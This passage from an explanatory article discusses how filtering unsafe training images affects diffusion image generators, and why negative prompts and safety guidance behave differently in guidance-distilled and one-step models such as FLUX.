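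In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models on different sets of images, keeping the architecture, settings and number of training steps the same. They started with 7.94 million images, of which a classifier judged 1.2 per cent unsafe. They trained one model on all the images, another on only the safe ones, and others on mixtures with extra copies of the unsafe ones. Nine tenths of their test prompts were adversarial.

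| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering did not measurably worsen FID, the match between images and captions, or a score trained on human preferences. On harmless prompts, about 1 per cent of images were flagged as unsafe, regardless of what the training data contained.

This is good evidence that removing a small share of unsafe images needn't damage a model in general. It is weaker evidence about Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose filter was strict enough to remove many harmless pictures of people. Most of the training images came from FLUX and Midjourney, which already draw people fairly well, and none of the quality measures checks anatomy. Such scores can also miss other damage. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that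 models modified for safety scored well on FID and caption matching but were worse than the original at rendering the right attributes and numbers of objects.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, which discarded any image that at least one of four classifiers flagged. It removed 14.7 per cent of the training images, but 13.6 per cent of the resulting model's outputs were still unsafe. Researchers can request access to the trained models, so someone could generate a few hundred images of women lying on grass with the filtered and unfiltered models and count the malformed bodies. That would test the users' theory far better than comparing releases.

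The text encoder also affects how often a model produces unsafe images. With no unsafe images in the training data, Friedrich and colleagues measured 14.7 per cent unsafe outputs with CLIP and 9.6 per cent with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained for safety. SafeCLIP isn't a language model, so this doesn't show how a generator behaves when its encoder is a chat model trained to refuse requests. Such an encoder might represent "nude" differently in both the main and the negative prompt, but this is untested speculation.

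When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of entirely safe photographs, the share of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 percentage points. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a released version of Stable Diffusion on landscapes may therefore weaken its protection without meaning to.

### Models with guidance built in

Developers make fast image generators by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce in a few steps what a slower "teacher" produces in many. In guidance distillation, the student also learns to output the teacher's guided prediction directly:

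student(text) ≈ ε(empty) + g · [ε(text) − ε(empty)]

where g is the guidance scale. The teacher needed two noise predictions to calculate this, but the student needs only one. The subtraction of the empty text is now part of the weights, so there is no separate unconditional prediction for a negative prompt to replace. FLUX.1-dev is a well-known model of this kind.

A programmer can still run the student twice, once for each prompt, and subtract one result from the other. But both results already include guidance, so the two scales multiply. In the portrait example, with g at 3.5, the student predicts (3.5, 0.7) for the portrait and (1.4, 3.5) for "glasses". Applying the usual formula at a scale of 7.5 gives about (17.2, −17.5), which is 3.5 times the (4.9, −5.0) of an ordinary model. A much lower second scale would avoid this. Applying guidance twice might explain part of FLUX-dev's loss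 of quality with an ordinary negative prompt in the DCS-Bench results, depending on the scale used there.

Negative prompts cause a more serious problem in one-step models, which go straight from random noise to a finished latent. Subtracting the model's output for the negative prompt combines two complete pictures, and no later step can repair the result. Nguyen and colleagues show that this produces visible blending. Ko and colleagues note that ordinary negative prompts can work less well when the predictions for the main and negative prompts differ greatly, especially in models with few steps.

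Nguyen and colleagues' alternative, NASA, subtracts inside the cross-attention layers, before the picture exists:

new Z = Z⁺ − α · Z⁻

This is the formula for orthogonal negative guidance without the correction for what the two prompts share. It adds about 2 per cent to the computation, whereas running the network twice doubles it. In the test, 100 images per model were generated from a small set of prompts, such as "A photo of a person" with "male" as the negative prompt, and those that left out the unwanted feature were counted.

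| Model | Steps | No negative prompt | Ordinary negative prompt | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 4 | 23% | 30% | 100% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 1 | 44% | 0% | 99% |
| SDXL-LCM | 4 | 43% | 14% | 97% |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 4 | 27% | 25% | 100% |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 1 | 25% | 0% | 100% |

When models generated images in a single step, the ordinary negative prompt never worked, and the unwanted feature appeared more often than with no negative prompt. Blending could explain this, because a trace of the unwanted picture remains visible. NASA's nearly perfect scores probably reflect easy prompts, since Ko and colleagues measured its removal rate on FLUX-schnell at only 66 per cent.

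The same team also used NASA during distillation to steer the student model away from undesirable images. A developer could use this technique to train a fixed negative prompt into a model. Users could not see it or switch it off, and might add a negative prompt that works against it.

Safety guidance runs into the same problem in these models as a user's negative prompt. A one-step model would have to apply Safe Latent Diffusion's whole correction at once, so a safety measure that works on the teacher may blur the student's pictures or fail to keep unsafe content out of them.

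### Finding out what a model does with the box

Support for negative prompts can differ even within one model family. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large along with Large Turbo, a distilled version that needs only four steps. A user who switches to Large Turbo to save time may find that a familiar negative prompt stops working.

A hosted service may ignore the negative prompt, use it for guidance, or have a language model work it into the main prompt. The language model could turn the negative prompt "lamp" into "a desk without a lamp", which tends to produce more lamps than a prompt that doesn't mention one. If the service lets users fix the seed, they can compare an empty negative prompt with one that names something prominent in the picture. If the images are identical, the service almost certainly ignored the negative prompt. Without a fixed seed, the comparison takes a few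 dozen images with each negative prompt.

Safety measures are harder to investigate from outside, and developers don't disclose the same details about every model. The published details for Stable Diffusion 2 include the source of the images, the detector and the threshold, so a researcher with access to the collection could rerun the filter and count the images of people it removed. The FAQ for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium refers to "embedded safeguards", a phrase that doesn't identify a filter a researcher could rerun.
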